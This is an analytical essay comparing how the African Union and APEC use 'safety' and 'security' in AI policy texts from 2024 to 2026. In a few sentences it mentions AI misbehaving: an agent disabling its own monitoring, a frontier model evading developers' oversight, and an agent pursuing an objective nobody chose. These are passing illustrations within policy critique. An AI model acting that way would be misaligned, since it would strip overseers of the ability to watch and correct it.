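The African Union (AU) usually writes "safety and security" as one phrase, whereas ASEAN defines each word separately. In the AU's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the phrase covers stolen data, faked videos, hate speech and autonomous weapons.

Ministers from the member states adopted the strategy at a session of the AU's Executive Council in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July 2024. The infrastructure and energy department of the AU Commission, the union's executive body, led the drafting, with technical support from UNESCO. The union's police agency, its centre for research on terrorism and its human rights commission also contributed. This range of contributors may be one reason the strategy covers far more topics than the guides that ASEAN left to its digital ministers.

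### Eleventh of fifteen areas for action

The strategy's subtitle is "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity". Its executive summary has five focus areas: using AI's benefits, addressing its risks, building capabilities, cooperating within Africa and abroad, and attracting investment. (A later chapter adds governance as a sixth, without explaining the change.)

Fifteen action areas put this into practice, and their proportions show that the strategy is mainly for building and adopting AI. Eight areas concern this work, from farms and clinics to start-ups, and the data, skills, research and money it requires. Three concern cooperation. The other four deal mainly with risk: governance and regulation, the integrity of information, ethical principles, and technical standards for the safety and security of AI systems, which are eleventh in the unranked list.

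The AU calculates that generative AI could add US$110 billion to US$220 billion a year to African economies if the continent captured 5% of the worldwide gain that the consulting firm McKinsey expects. It also acknowledges that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa is lacking. Like ASEAN, it gives no comparable figure for AI's harms.

### Four groups of risk

Section 1.4.2 of the strategy sorts the main risks of AI in Africa into four groups.

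| Group | Risks in the group |
|---|---|
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, fresh water for cooling data centres, electronic waste |
| System-level | Bias and discrimination, breaches of privacy |
| Structural | Wider gaps between men and women, job losses, the "AI divide", threats to intellectual property |
| Risks to African values | Misinformation and hate speech, manipulated elections, unlawful surveillance, foreign influence, misuse of indigenous knowledge |

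This list omits cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, although the first two appear later in the strategy. It also omits the simplest risk, that a system fails at its job, for instance by telling a farmer to spray the wrong chemical.

One unusual risk on the African Union's list is the "AI divide", meaning unequal access to AI and unequal digital skills, which could deepen existing inequalities, limit people's opportunities and make Africa less competitive. A country can therefore be harmed without using any AI. A health ministry that delays a diagnostic tool for another year of testing lowers one risk on the list but raises this one. In the frontier-safety texts, waiting may lead to financial losses or deaths, but it is not listed as a danger of AI.

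The strategy also lists foreign influence among the main risks, because AI developed outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty, Pan-African values and civil liberties. This harm can occur without criminal use or a faulty product. If a country's schools came to rely on a foreign chatbot for history lessons, its education ministry would lose some influence over what children learn, even if every answer were accurate. ASEAN's page on systemic risks does not include foreign influence.

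The AU is less consistent about culture. It worries that AI systems will appropriate indigenous knowledge, but also that they will represent it too thinly and so marginalise it. In another passage, it counts Africa's slow progress in digitising its heritage as an advantage, because this makes the heritage less vulnerable to misuse. A community that keeps its stories and remedies offline protects them from being copied, but AI models will then contain almost no information about them. The AU recommends more work on African languages and on preserving heritage with AI, so it has apparently chosen to have this knowledge represented rather than keep it offline.

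### From hackers to armies

Section 2.4.4.2, "Addressing AI Safety and Security", opens by defining AI systems as "safe and secure" if unauthorised or malicious people cannot get into them, no data breaches occur, and operators quickly find, resolve and isolate any breach that does occur. This definition covers only security, meaning the protection of AI systems from attack. A hospital's diagnostic program that missed half of all tumours would still count as safe and secure, provided that nobody had hacked it. ASEAN's definition of safety would apply to this case, although it lets the company concerned decide a great deal.

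The strategy departs from its definition one paragraph later, where it describes how AI can spread misinformation and hate speech, assist violence against women and enable illegal surveillance, all of which can discredit elections and increase violence. None of this requires a breach of an AI system, since an image generator that works exactly as its maker intended is enough. "Security" here means protecting people and states from threats that AI creates, but the strategy doesn't acknowledge this change in meaning. Harmful stereotypes, which most texts would treat as bias, appear in the same sentence as the new safety and security challenges of generative AI.

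The section then describes threats of three kinds:

- In the digital sphere, they include cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation, images of child sexual abuse and illegal surveillance.
- In politics, synthetic media can wear away trust in government and discourage people from taking part.
- Physical risks arise as generative AI becomes part of critical infrastructure and military systems.

A footnote credits this list to a British government paper on generative AI, an annex to a discussion paper on frontier AI. So the African strategy's most specific passage on safety draws on work by the government that hosted the Bletchley summit. The AU's idea of safety is partly borrowed, and its drafters had seen British work on frontier AI.

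For the physical threats, unlike the others, the strategy describes only where the harm would happen. A power station could fail because a hacker took over its AI, or because the AI made a mistake or pursued a goal its operators did not intend. These causes call for different precautions, but the AU does not distinguish them.

It is more specific about war. Besides autonomous weapons, it describes how a complex AI system could wrongly predict a conflict and help start one, which is the best-explained failure in the section. Suppose one country's system wrongly classifies a neighbour's military exercise as preparation for an attack. The country moves troops to the border, the neighbour's system detects the movement and recommends deploying troops too, and each step seems to confirm the other side's forecast. ASEAN's guides contain nothing similar because they exclude purely military systems.

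The AU's strategy has one subsection on bias, gender and language and another on safety and security, both under a heading about "Responsible, Safe and Secure AI". Under this heading, the AU warns that generative models in English carry the worldviews of advanced countries and threaten Africa's linguistic diversity. The idea of human security probably connects this concern about language with the concern about autonomous weapons, because it centres on people's lives, livelihoods and dignity as well as on the state. The strategy lists human security under Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan, as part of the goal of a peaceful and secure Africa. One of the strategy's guiding principles also calls for societies in which everyone enjoys safety and security and the natural environment is protected.

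There is a good argument for this breadth. Where hate speech has led to killings, an official who treats it only as a content issue for the communications ministry has misjudged the danger. But the phrase becomes less useful as it covers more. If safety includes stereotypes, phishing and drones, a small ministry cannot work out what steps to take from an instruction to ensure "the highest standard of AI safety and security".

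The AU's requests to member states are narrower than its list of threats. It asks governments to upgrade their cybersecurity, adapt children's online safety laws to the risks of AI, and train police and regulators to enforce those laws. In this section, it does not ask anyone to test a model before people use it. But in the chapter on governance, it recommends impact assessments, contests in which citizens look for dangerous flaws, and public registers of the AI systems in use and any incidents they cause.

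Cyberattacks, fraud and military use all score 3 on the scale from 0 to 3 because the strategy links them to stronger cybersecurity or to an expert group. AI help with biological or chemical weapons, one of the main concerns in the Bletchley Declaration, scores 0.

### "Advanced and complex" AI systems

In the strategy's call for action, the AU asks member states to write flexible rules for the safety and security challenges of "advanced and complex AI Systems", but it never defines the term. In the executive summary, advanced systems make familiar risks such as bias and disinformation harder to deal with. In the section on safety, the new challenges come from generative AI and large language models, and the "complex" systems are those that might misjudge a military crisis. The term therefore seems to cover recent AI that is difficult to inspect, whether or not it is among the most capable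 available. A regulator could not tell from the strategy whether the term includes a small chatbot that anyone can download.

One proposal resembles control over frontier AI. The AU wants an independent regional ethics board to review applications from research groups before they develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a significant potential impact on African societies. The Bletchley Declaration contains no such step. But the companies that train the largest models are mostly in the United States and China, and the strategy would not oblige them to apply. It is also unclear whether the board could refuse an application.

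The strategy mentions "existential risks" once, in the chapter on global governance, which assigns the AU Commission to lead Africa's part in debates about them. It does not explain what these risks are. The mention fits the scale poorly because it meets the test for level 3 (a responsible body) without the explanation that level 2 requires. It is best read as a commitment to take part in the debates.

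The strategy does not explicitly mention loss of control. It comes closest when it reports that in 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the continent's human rights charter, called on states to maintain human control over AI and wanted this codified as a human rights principle. The AU did not include it among its own eight principles. The strategy's definition of AI also makes misalignment hard to express, because it describes systems that pursue objectives "identified by humans". Many definitions of AI do the same, but such wording does not cover the agent in the coin experiment, which pursued an objective nobody had chosen.

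### The Peace and Security Council

The Peace and Security Council, the AU's standing body for preventing and resolving conflicts, held a meeting on AI on 13 June 2024, a month before the Accra session. Many of the requests in the Council's *Communiqué* (2024) treat AI as an instrument of peace, whereas the strategy mostly treats it as something to guard against or protect. The Council wanted AI to detect early signs of conflict, support mediation, combat false information and identify cyberattacks.

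To address the dangers of AI, the Council asked the AU Commission for rules on the responsible use of AI in military operations, a comprehensive study of AI's impact on peace and democracy, and an advisory group of experts. It also ordered a common African position on how humanitarian law applies to AI in armed conflict, and a broader one on AI, peace and development. A common position is a stance that African governments agree to defend together in international negotiations.

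Foreign ministers discussed the subject at the Council's meeting on 20 March 2025. According to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the Council, they called for an African charter on AI and stressed the need for a body such as an "AU Watch Center" to monitor AI developments worldwide and inform member states. Of all the AU's plans, such a centre would have been the most useful for addressing frontier risks, because its staff would have been responsible for noticing when a new model could do something dangerous.

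On 16 April 2026, the ministers met again. Gedion Timothewos, the Ethiopian foreign minister who chaired the session, described AI as an active force already reshaping institutions, according to the Ethiopian News Agency's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026). In its *Communiqué* (2026), the AU Peace and Security Council did not mention the watch centre, but it asked the Commission and its advisers to keep monitoring AI and report on emerging risks.

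The main new theme is sovereignty. The Council wants Africa to shape and control its own AI technology, and it recommends industrial policies that keep data within the continent, transfer technology and support the disclosure of source code. Supporting disclosure is in tension with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which treats a leak of source code as a security threat. Disclosing code under an agreement differs from leaking it, but the code could then be stolen from any government that holds a copy. The Council sees a greater danger in depending on software that Africans cannot examine.

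Its paragraph on misuse lists cybercrime, disinformation, privacy violations, technology-facilitated violence and the potential weaponisation of AI. The remedy it gives is to narrow the gap in AI capability through better access to electricity, computing power, data and expertise. Expertise would help, because a police force without trained analysts cannot trace a deepfake. More electricity and computing power would help less, and might benefit fraudsters just as much.

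The Council also supports rules in line with "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from negotiations over autonomous weapons, where it usually means that a person must exercise real judgment over the use of force. The Council mentions it together with international humanitarian law, so probably has weapons in mind. An officer who properly considers each drone strike would satisfy the principle, even if developers could not stop a frontier model from evading their oversight.

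Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, see the April meeting as the start of a shift. They describe the Council's first communiqué as "techno-optimism" and welcome the later emphasis on sovereignty, law and Africa's place in the world. They somewhat overdraw the contrast, since the 2024 text already ordered rules for military AI and a position on humanitarian law. Their list of gaps is more persuasive. They want the Council to pay more attention to autonomous drones and algorithmic targeting, now that drones have become a preferred weapon in several African conflicts. They also want it to examine the environmental cost of data centres, the effect of automation on young people's jobs, and biometric surveillance. They do not include loss of control over frontier models among the gaps.

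Dersso and Habu also warn that AU bodies are producing separate AI policies that may be inconsistent. The strategy came from the department for infrastructure, while the work on peace comes from the department for political affairs. ASEAN has a similar division between its pillars. In the AU, though, each department also writes about the other's subject, so inconsistent coverage of weapons is a greater risk than a lack of coverage.

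The Council's idea of security extends to violence against women. Amani Africa reports that in March 2026 the Council held a session on AI and technology-facilitated violence and directed its advisers to include women's concerns in the common position. *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women* (Whitehead, 2026) says that by November the union was calling on countries to include AI-driven threats and online abuse in their existing national plans on women, peace and security. AI governance was also one of four topics when the Council met its European Union counterpart in Addis Ababa that month, alongside maritime security, terrorism, and women, peace and security (allAfrica, 2026).

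### What became of the promises

The strategy's first phase, in 2025 and 2026, was for setting up institutions, including an advisory board and centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects begin in 2028. The institutions should therefore be in place by late 2026, though it is too early to expect results.

The Commission established the expert group on peace and security in March 2025 as the AU's advisory group on AI, governance, peace and security, in response to the Council's decision of June 2024. It has nine members who serve for four years, according to TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*. Itodo, who runs the Nigerian civic organisation Yiaga Africa, became its chair. The African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* describes a mandate that includes peacebuilding, elections, cybersecurity, early warning of conflict and the ethics of military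 AI, and requires a report every six months. The nine part-time advisers can draft a diplomatic position on these subjects, but they cannot test models and have not been asked to.

In December 2025, nine months after the Commission created their group, the advisers met in Nairobi to discuss their plans. Their main products, the study and the common position, were late, and in April 2026 the Council asked the Commission to speed up both. The Council had ordered the study "as soon as possible" almost two years earlier.

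There is no comparable record of the promised annual conference on AI safety and security. Amani Africa's review of the union's work up to April 2026 mentions no such event. It does report that the AU's heads of state decided in February 2026 to hold an annual "AI for Africa Conference", after a first one in Cape Town in September 2025. AU-PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration* also records a large policy dialogue in Addis Ababa in May 2025, with participants from more than 40 African countries. The union can evidently bring people together to discuss AI. The difference is the subject, because a safety conference has to discuss what might go wrong, while a general one can fill its programme with investment and start-ups.

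Common technical standards were the vaguest of the three promises. They make up the whole eleventh action area in the executive summary, but the section on safety and security does not list writing them as an action. The strategy names no body to draft them and no system they would cover first. The Council's communiqué of April 2026 calls for regulatory frameworks and perhaps a charter. These are legal instruments, whereas a technical standard would have to specify, for example, which tests a medical AI system must pass and what error rate is acceptable.

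The strategy also promised a centre of excellence on AI safety and security to analyse risks to politics, infrastructure and the digital space. In April 2026 the Council directed the Commission only to "explore" an African centre of excellence on AI in general.

Binding law would probably take longer. The Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, was adopted in 2014 but did not enter into force until June 2023. Africa's smaller regional groupings may act sooner. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that East African ministers had a draft AI strategy for their community before them in November 2026.

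### A definition from African researchers

The clearest African definition of AI safety comes from outside the AU. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a scientific field that identifies and addresses the "security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical, and existential risks and harms" of frontier AI models. This definition includes existential risk and nearly everything in the AU's four groups.

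The paper defines safety and security separately, whereas the AU joins them. Safety means preventing unintended harm of any size, from a technical failure to a large social or economic effect. Security is narrower and mainly means protecting models, data and infrastructure from malicious interference. The paper also defines alignment, which the AU does not, as making a system's objectives and behaviour reliably match human intentions. Its definition of safety does not fully fit its account of African risks, which begins with malicious uses. A fraudster who clones a voice intends the harm, so "unintended harm" would exclude this case. Many of the paper's examples, such as facial recognition cameras, also have little to do with frontier models. In practice, the paper uses a broader definition that it also states, in which AI safety concerns significant threats to the security of people and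 the environment.

Segun and colleagues take their three categories (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* but illustrate them with African cases. Under malicious use, they describe fears that police in Uganda and the authorities in the Zimbabwean city of Bulawayo could use facial recognition cameras against critics. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated accounts spread falsehoods that worsened ethnic tensions. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to generate comments meant to influence Ghana's presidential election.

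In several of these examples, the possible wrongdoer is a government. The executive summary of the AU's strategy also lists surveillance as a risk, but the sections on risks and on safety specify "unlawful" or "illegal" surveillance. A government can therefore exempt its own surveillance by making it legal, an exception that independent researchers have no need to protect.

They also put foreign influence under malicious use, with examples such as a plan by the Chinese company Huawei to invest US$430 million in African data centres. This investment would fit better among the systemic risks. It may well create dependence, but a company that builds a data centre for profit is not misusing AI.

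Segun and colleagues propose a plan with five points:

1. Base AI policy on the human rights of the people most vulnerable to its social and economic harms.
2. Establish an African AI Safety Institute.
3. Teach the public about AI.
4. Develop an early warning system, with sets of tests in at least 25 African languages.
5. Hold an annual AU forum on AI safety and security.

The last point repeats a promise the AU made the previous year, which is further evidence that the conference had not started by August 2025. The institute and the language tests would add the most. Africa has about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Amani Africa, so an African institute could not train rival models to study. It could still question foreign models in Hausa or Amharic through their ordinary interfaces and publish the answers. This takes little computing power, and few foreign testers are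 equipped to do it. The institute would need the developer's consent to inspect the inside of a closed model.

Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and that none had a dedicated safety institute. The University of Cape Town's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which summarizes their paper, names Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa as the states with meaningful activity.

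### Ratings of strategies and speeches

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) tried to measure how much African governments say about safety. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements that ten governments and the AU issued between 2023 and 2026, as well as AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the AU. They read every document in full and rated it by hand, because the collection was too small and varied for automated text analysis.

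All fourteen strategies and frameworks received a "high" rating for their emphasis on development. Their safety ratings, which measure how prominent ethics, governance and risk management are in the text, varied much more.

| Country or body | Safety in strategy | Safety in public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
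| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| Benin | Low | Not rated |
| Egypt | Low | Not rated |
| Mauritania | Low | Not rated |
| Senegal | Low | Not rated |
| Uganda | Not rated | Low |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |

Six of the thirteen national strategies rate low on safety. Nine countries have ratings for both their strategy and their public statements. In four of them (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda), safety is less prominent in the statements than in the strategy. Four others show no difference, and South Africa's statements rate higher than its strategy. The AU shows no gap between what it writes about safety and what it says in public.

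The gap between strategies and speeches comes from how each is written. Consultants, civil servants and international organisations often help write strategies, which now usually include a chapter on risk. A minister opening a technology fair chooses a few points for an audience that includes investors. The speech may be better evidence of the minister's priorities, but it is weaker evidence of what the ministry will do. Iluobe and Selvan caution that strategies often contain aspirations beyond a government's capacity, and that neither strategies nor speeches measure implementation.

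A high rating does not indicate concern about frontier AI. Iluobe and Selvan distinguish "proximate" safety, which covers present and fairly manageable harms such as disinformation, bias and cybercrime, from "structural" safety, which covers the concentration of power, the weakening of democratic oversight and the possibility that advanced systems pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Where African governments discuss safety, they overwhelmingly discuss the proximate kind. Nigeria's high rating, for example, reflects a formal framework for assessing and categorising risks. (The authors also consider, and find incomplete, the argument that safety is a luxury for poor states.)

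The paper's claim that structural risks receive almost no attention goes too far by its own definition. It counts technological dependence and the concentration of corporate power as structural risks, yet it treats the discussion of "data colonialism" and platform power in Kenya's strategy as attention to proximate risk. The AU's strategy lists foreign influence among its main risks, and the Council's communiqué of April 2026 repeatedly raises sovereignty. African texts do address the structural risk that a few foreign companies will control AI, but they mostly omit the other structural risk, that nobody will be able to control it.

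The method has other weaknesses, some of which the paper acknowledges. It includes only statements in which AI was a central subject and leaves out some material because of language and translation problems, so French, Arabic and Portuguese sources may be underrepresented. Most African countries have no AI strategy and could not be compared, so the thirteen that were are among the most engaged, and the average country probably says less about safety. The paper does not report whether two people rating the same document independently would agree, which is a serious omission when the difference between "medium" and "medium-high" is a matter of judgment. Its introduction also refers to twelve countries, while its method section and table have thirteen.

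Some of Iluobe and Selvan's ratings seem inconsistent with their discussion. They name South Africa among the countries that emphasise governance most and Ethiopia among those that focus on adoption, but they rate Ethiopia's strategy higher on safety. The ratings of public statements may explain this, since they place South Africa above Ethiopia. The difference between low and high ratings is probably reliable enough to use, but finer distinctions are not.

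## Why does APEC speak of secure AI more than of safe AI?

APEC's governments mostly write "secure" on its own, whereas the African Union writes "safety and security" as one phrase. APEC's leaders used "secure" this way in the AI Initiative of November 2025, and four more texts followed in 2026, when China was host. The ministers for telecommunications and digital policy agreed a statement in Chengdu on 23 July (APEC, 2026), and an AI forum held there the next day produced the *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (APEC, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, the leaders adopted a general text, the *Shenzhen Outlook* (APEC, 2026), and a separate statement on "digital and emerging technologies" (APEC, 2026).

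The table counts the key words in these texts and gives what each describes. For the Outlook, the count covers the section on innovation.

| Text | "Secure" | "Safe" or "safety" | "Risk" | "Misuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Initiative, November 2025 | 4: AI ecosystems, adoption of AI, infrastructure (twice) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chengdu ministers, July 2026 | 4: access to networks, communication infrastructure, the digital environment, the use of digital technologies | 1: the digital environment | 3: data breaches, scams and misuse | 1: AI and other emerging technologies |
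| Chengdu forum, July 2026 | 2: development and deployment of AI, AI infrastructure | 0 | 2: not specified | 0 |
| Shenzhen Outlook, November 2026 | 1: the innovation ecosystem | 0 | 1: data breaches, scams and misuse | 1: digital and emerging technologies |
| Shenzhen technologies statement, November 2026 | 0 | 1: safety at work | 0 | 0 |

"Secure" occurs eleven times. "Safe" or "safety" occurs twice, neither time describing an AI system, and "control" does not occur.

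### Incheon and the AI Initiative

APEC's digital and AI ministers discussed safety before any of these texts, when they first met on 4 August 2025 in Incheon, South Korea. According to the OECD's *APEC Digital & AI Ministerial Meeting* (2026), their statement set out a common vision focused on innovation, connectivity and safety, and the meeting addressed the need for a coordinated response to "AI-driven threats". This is a short paraphrase, so it is a more reliable guide to the ministers' topics than to their wording. If it is accurate, APEC ministers were discussing safety three months before the leaders adopted a five-year programme that does not mention it.

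The word "risk" is missing from that programme too. The nearest phrase in APEC's text is a promise of "addressing challenges in the rapidly evolving digital landscape". The leaders want AI ecosystems to be secure, but they do not specify against what. An ecosystem presumably includes data centres, companies and users as well as AI models, though the Initiative uses the word "models" only for models of public-private partnership. When "secure" refers to something more specific, it refers to infrastructure, usually alongside "resilient", so "AI security" here mostly means keeping the equipment behind AI protected and running.

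The Initiative leaves out a good deal. Suppose the customs office at the Peruvian port of Callao buys an AI system that picks containers for inspection. Officials who followed the Initiative closely would have a reason to protect the server from smugglers but no instruction to check whether the system picks the right containers.

A few clauses could support such checks. The leaders encourage voluntary reviews of AI's "readiness and impact" in each economy, and impact can include harm. But the stated purpose of the reviews is to understand how far an economy has developed and adopted AI and to identify its priorities. The leaders also want the public to learn about responsible use of AI, "leading to strengthened consumer confidence in AI applications". Good public education would sometimes reduce that confidence, because people who learn how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice ought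 to trust it less.

In the Initiative, the leaders also "acknowledge" South Korea's decision to establish the Asia-Pacific AI Center, and they specify that South Korea will pay for it and run it independently. They also acknowledge similar efforts by other economies. The Center's tasks are to build skills, promote innovation and help the region share information, and do not include testing models. ASEAN's AI Safety Network, which ASEAN's leaders had endorsed less than a week earlier, has a similar emphasis on sharing knowledge, but its name includes "safety". The two Chengdu texts and the Shenzhen technologies statement do not mention the Center.

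### Scams come first in Chengdu

In Chengdu, the ministers named risks that the leaders had left out of their Initiative eight months earlier. In a section on a "Trusted Digital Environment", they acknowledged "risks such as data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of AI". They were probably returning to an earlier concern of their own rather than changing direction, since the same group of ministers had already discussed AI-driven threats in Incheon.

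Scams get by far the most attention. The ministers express "deep concern" about their escalation and say that they threaten people's and firms' financial security, erode trust in digital systems and undermine confidence in the digital economy. They also want members to share measures against scams. The passage is not limited to scams that involve AI. A gang can send false delivery notices by text message without AI, although cloned voices and fluent translation make such gangs more effective.

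The misuse of AI, by contrast, is the last item in the list, and the ministers do not explain it. It could mean deepfakes, cyberattacks or help with a biological weapon. On the scale from 0 to 3, scams score 3 because the ministers tie them to an action, and data breaches score 3 because the ministers propose sharing good practice on data protection. The misuse of AI scores 1 because the ministers offer only the general remedy they apply to the whole list, a call for "innovation that addresses these risks", supported by exchanges of information. Loss of control and AI help with weapons both score 0.

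Scams are a good place to begin because they have many victims, they cross borders, and no government wants to defend them in a negotiation. Progress would not require the United States and China to agree about anything else. But the word "deliberate" limits the passage to harm that somebody intends. It would not cover a bank's AI system that wrongly refused thousands of loans, or an agent that disabled its own monitoring.

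The High-Level Forum on AI met the next day and was less specific, although AI was its whole subject. Its statement has a heading on "the secure development and deployment of AI" and mentions risks twice without naming any. It says members should "consider policies that address risks", but every government can claim to do this already. The forum's main practical commitment is to hold policy dialogues on AI during the plenary meetings of APEC's Digital Economy Steering Group. The dialogues are to cover innovation, adoption, access and "other emerging issues". The last of these topics is the best opening in any of these texts for an official who wants to raise frontier risks at APEC.

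Both Chengdu statements do connect security with models, in one sentence that is almost the same in each. It says that members should support open-source models and projects that have "strong security assurance" during development and release. Anyone can inspect, copy and change open-source software. Security assurance normally means checking that nobody has planted malicious code in it or left a flaw that attackers can use. These checks are valuable for AI models because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, but they would not normally cover what the model will help its users do.

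### How "AI" disappeared in Shenzhen

The leaders who met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026 kept an edited version of the list from Chengdu. The Outlook encourages members to address "potential risks" such as data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of "digital and emerging technologies", although data breaches and scams already happen every day. The leaders dropped the ministers' "deep concern" from the passage. They also dropped the goal of a "safe, secure" digital environment and wrote only that they want to "strengthen and enhance" the digital environment.

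The most striking edit is that "AI" now appears in the Outlook's section on innovation only in the title of the 2025 Initiative. The same is true of the whole technologies statement, which the leaders adopted on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). The new phrases closely follow those in the older texts.

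| Earlier wording | Wording in Shenzhen |
|---|---|
| "the AI transition" (Initiative) | "the digital and emerging technologies transition" |
| "digital and AI literacy and foundational AI knowledge" (Initiative) | "digital and emerging technologies literacy and foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge" |
| "deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies" (Chengdu ministers) | "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes" |

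Somebody almost certainly took a sentence about AI from the 2025 Initiative and replaced the word "AI" to produce the phrase in the second row, because hardly anyone would write that phrase from scratch. A translator cannot be responsible, because APEC works in English and the Chinese version follows the same pattern. In Xinhua's *聚焦APEC丨亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026), the Chinese term for AI likewise occurs only in the Initiative's title.

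The technologies statement is about work. The leaders want to use technology to create good jobs, retrain workers, match people with vacancies and help small firms grow. They promise to protect workers' rights, and they assign the follow-up to APEC's working group on human resources. The statement uses "safety" only once, in the phrase "occupational safety and health", which technology is supposed to improve. For example, a warehouse could use cameras and AI to warn people about passing forklifts. Here, as in the India-ASEAN agreement on disasters, AI is a means of protection rather than a source of danger.

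EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026), which relies on APEC's own account of 16 November, describes a Chinese draft that encouraged the use of AI in health care, education and energy, and called for "safe and trusted" development and action on digital divides. The adopted technologies statement covers all three sectors and the improvement of digital access, but it does not include "safe and trusted" or any substitute for it. The overlap suggests that the statement grew out of the Chinese draft, though no public document confirms this.

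### A trade forum's vocabulary

APEC's economic mandate is the simplest explanation for its wording, and the mandate is well documented in its texts. In the Outlook, the leaders call APEC "the premier forum for regional economic cooperation". The mandate also explains most of the harms named in APEC's texts. The Chengdu ministers describe scams as damaging to savings, trust and the digital economy, all of which a trade forum exists to promote. Biological weapons and autonomous drones are matters for other forums.

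But the mandate does not explain why AI should be "secure" and not "safe". Trade officials regularly deal with the safety of imported toys, cars and medicines. In Shenzhen the leaders wrote about safe transport links and safety at work, and they could have asked for safe AI products too without touching on military affairs. The mandate also cannot explain why AI was named in July but not in November, since the mandate had not changed.

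A better, narrower explanation is that APEC's officials may simply have applied a familiar phrase about networks to AI. The Initiative leaves much of the follow-up to the Digital Economy Steering Group and to a working group on telecommunications and information. People who run networks worry about intruders and breakdowns, and they call a network that withstands both "secure and resilient". The Chengdu ministers use these words for communication infrastructure, and the forum uses nearly the same adjectives for AI infrastructure. This explanation is an inference from the wording and the division of work, but it doesn't assume a hidden dispute.

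### Washington and Beijing

Any APEC text on AI needs the consent of both the United States and China, which disagree on the role of international bodies in governing AI. When the leaders adopted the Initiative in 2025, President Xi Jinping was promoting a world AI organisation and the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies, according to Dawn (2025). The Initiative acknowledges members' "different approaches to their respective AI policies", and the Chengdu ministers repeated the clause with "digital" added.

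Relations were no easier in Shenzhen. On 16 November, two days before the leaders met, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The next day Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials, argued that AI should benefit all of humanity and not belong exclusively to particular countries or groups, Sing Tao Daily's *APEC深圳峰會成果文件磋商啟動 中方強調AI應普惠全人類* (2026) reports. President Donald Trump then told the leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026).

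Washington may have had "AI" and "safe" struck from the Chinese draft. The US government seems to dislike the word "safe". In June 2025 its Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An American objection would also explain why the edits in Shenzhen are so mechanical, since replacing one term throughout is a quick way to save a text when time is short.

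The evidence for this is only circumstantial, and no public record shows who asked for the change. The United States had accepted a programme with "AI" in its title in 2025. In Chengdu, four months before Shenzhen, it let ministers write about the "deliberate misuse of AI" and a "safe" digital environment, so it had no fixed rule against either word. It may have objected to a new AI agreement with China as host, or to a text signed by leaders rather than ministers. Another member could have objected, or China might have offered the vaguer term to keep something on technology.

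"Secure" is easier to negotiate than "safe" because the two governments can agree on it while wanting different things. An American official may take secure AI infrastructure to mean infrastructure without Chinese equipment, while a Chinese official may take it to mean infrastructure that American export controls cannot interrupt. A promise of safe AI is harder to agree on because eventually someone has to propose a test that a product can fail. This plausibly explains the pattern up to July 2026. In November, though, the technologies statement used neither word about AI, so even "secure" was evidently not essential to an agreement.

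### What the host decides

The host clearly influences what APEC discusses. South Korea's AI centre appears in the Initiative that South Korea hosted. In May 2026 China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, asked for a "roadmap for innovation-driven growth" in AI and the digital economy (APEC, 2026). By August China had proposed AI as one of the subjects on which the leaders should reach an agreement (APEC, *Senior Officials Push for Practical Outcomes as Economic Pressures Mount*, 2026). Without those proposals, the Shenzhen technologies statement might not exist.

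Hosting APEC does not guarantee control over the wording. China wanted a "Shenzhen declaration" with tangible results on AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders' Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026), but the leaders adopted an "Outlook" instead. This broke with the custom of calling the leaders' joint text a declaration, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *APEC联合宣言一改惯例改称《展望》 重申维护供应链韧性* (2026). The word "secure" was also common under both South Korea, the host in 2025, and China, the host in 2026, through the first seven months of that year, so neither host's drafting habits alone can explain it.

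Chen's public remarks need careful reading for the same reason. On 17 November, Chen told reporters that members had discussed "the safe deployment and responsible application of AI" and had reached an important consensus. Stan (2026) points out in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* that Chen gave no details of this consensus. English-language headlines announced that APEC was focusing on safe AI. The texts adopted two days later do not use that phrase, although the Outlook supports "responsible approaches" to technology.

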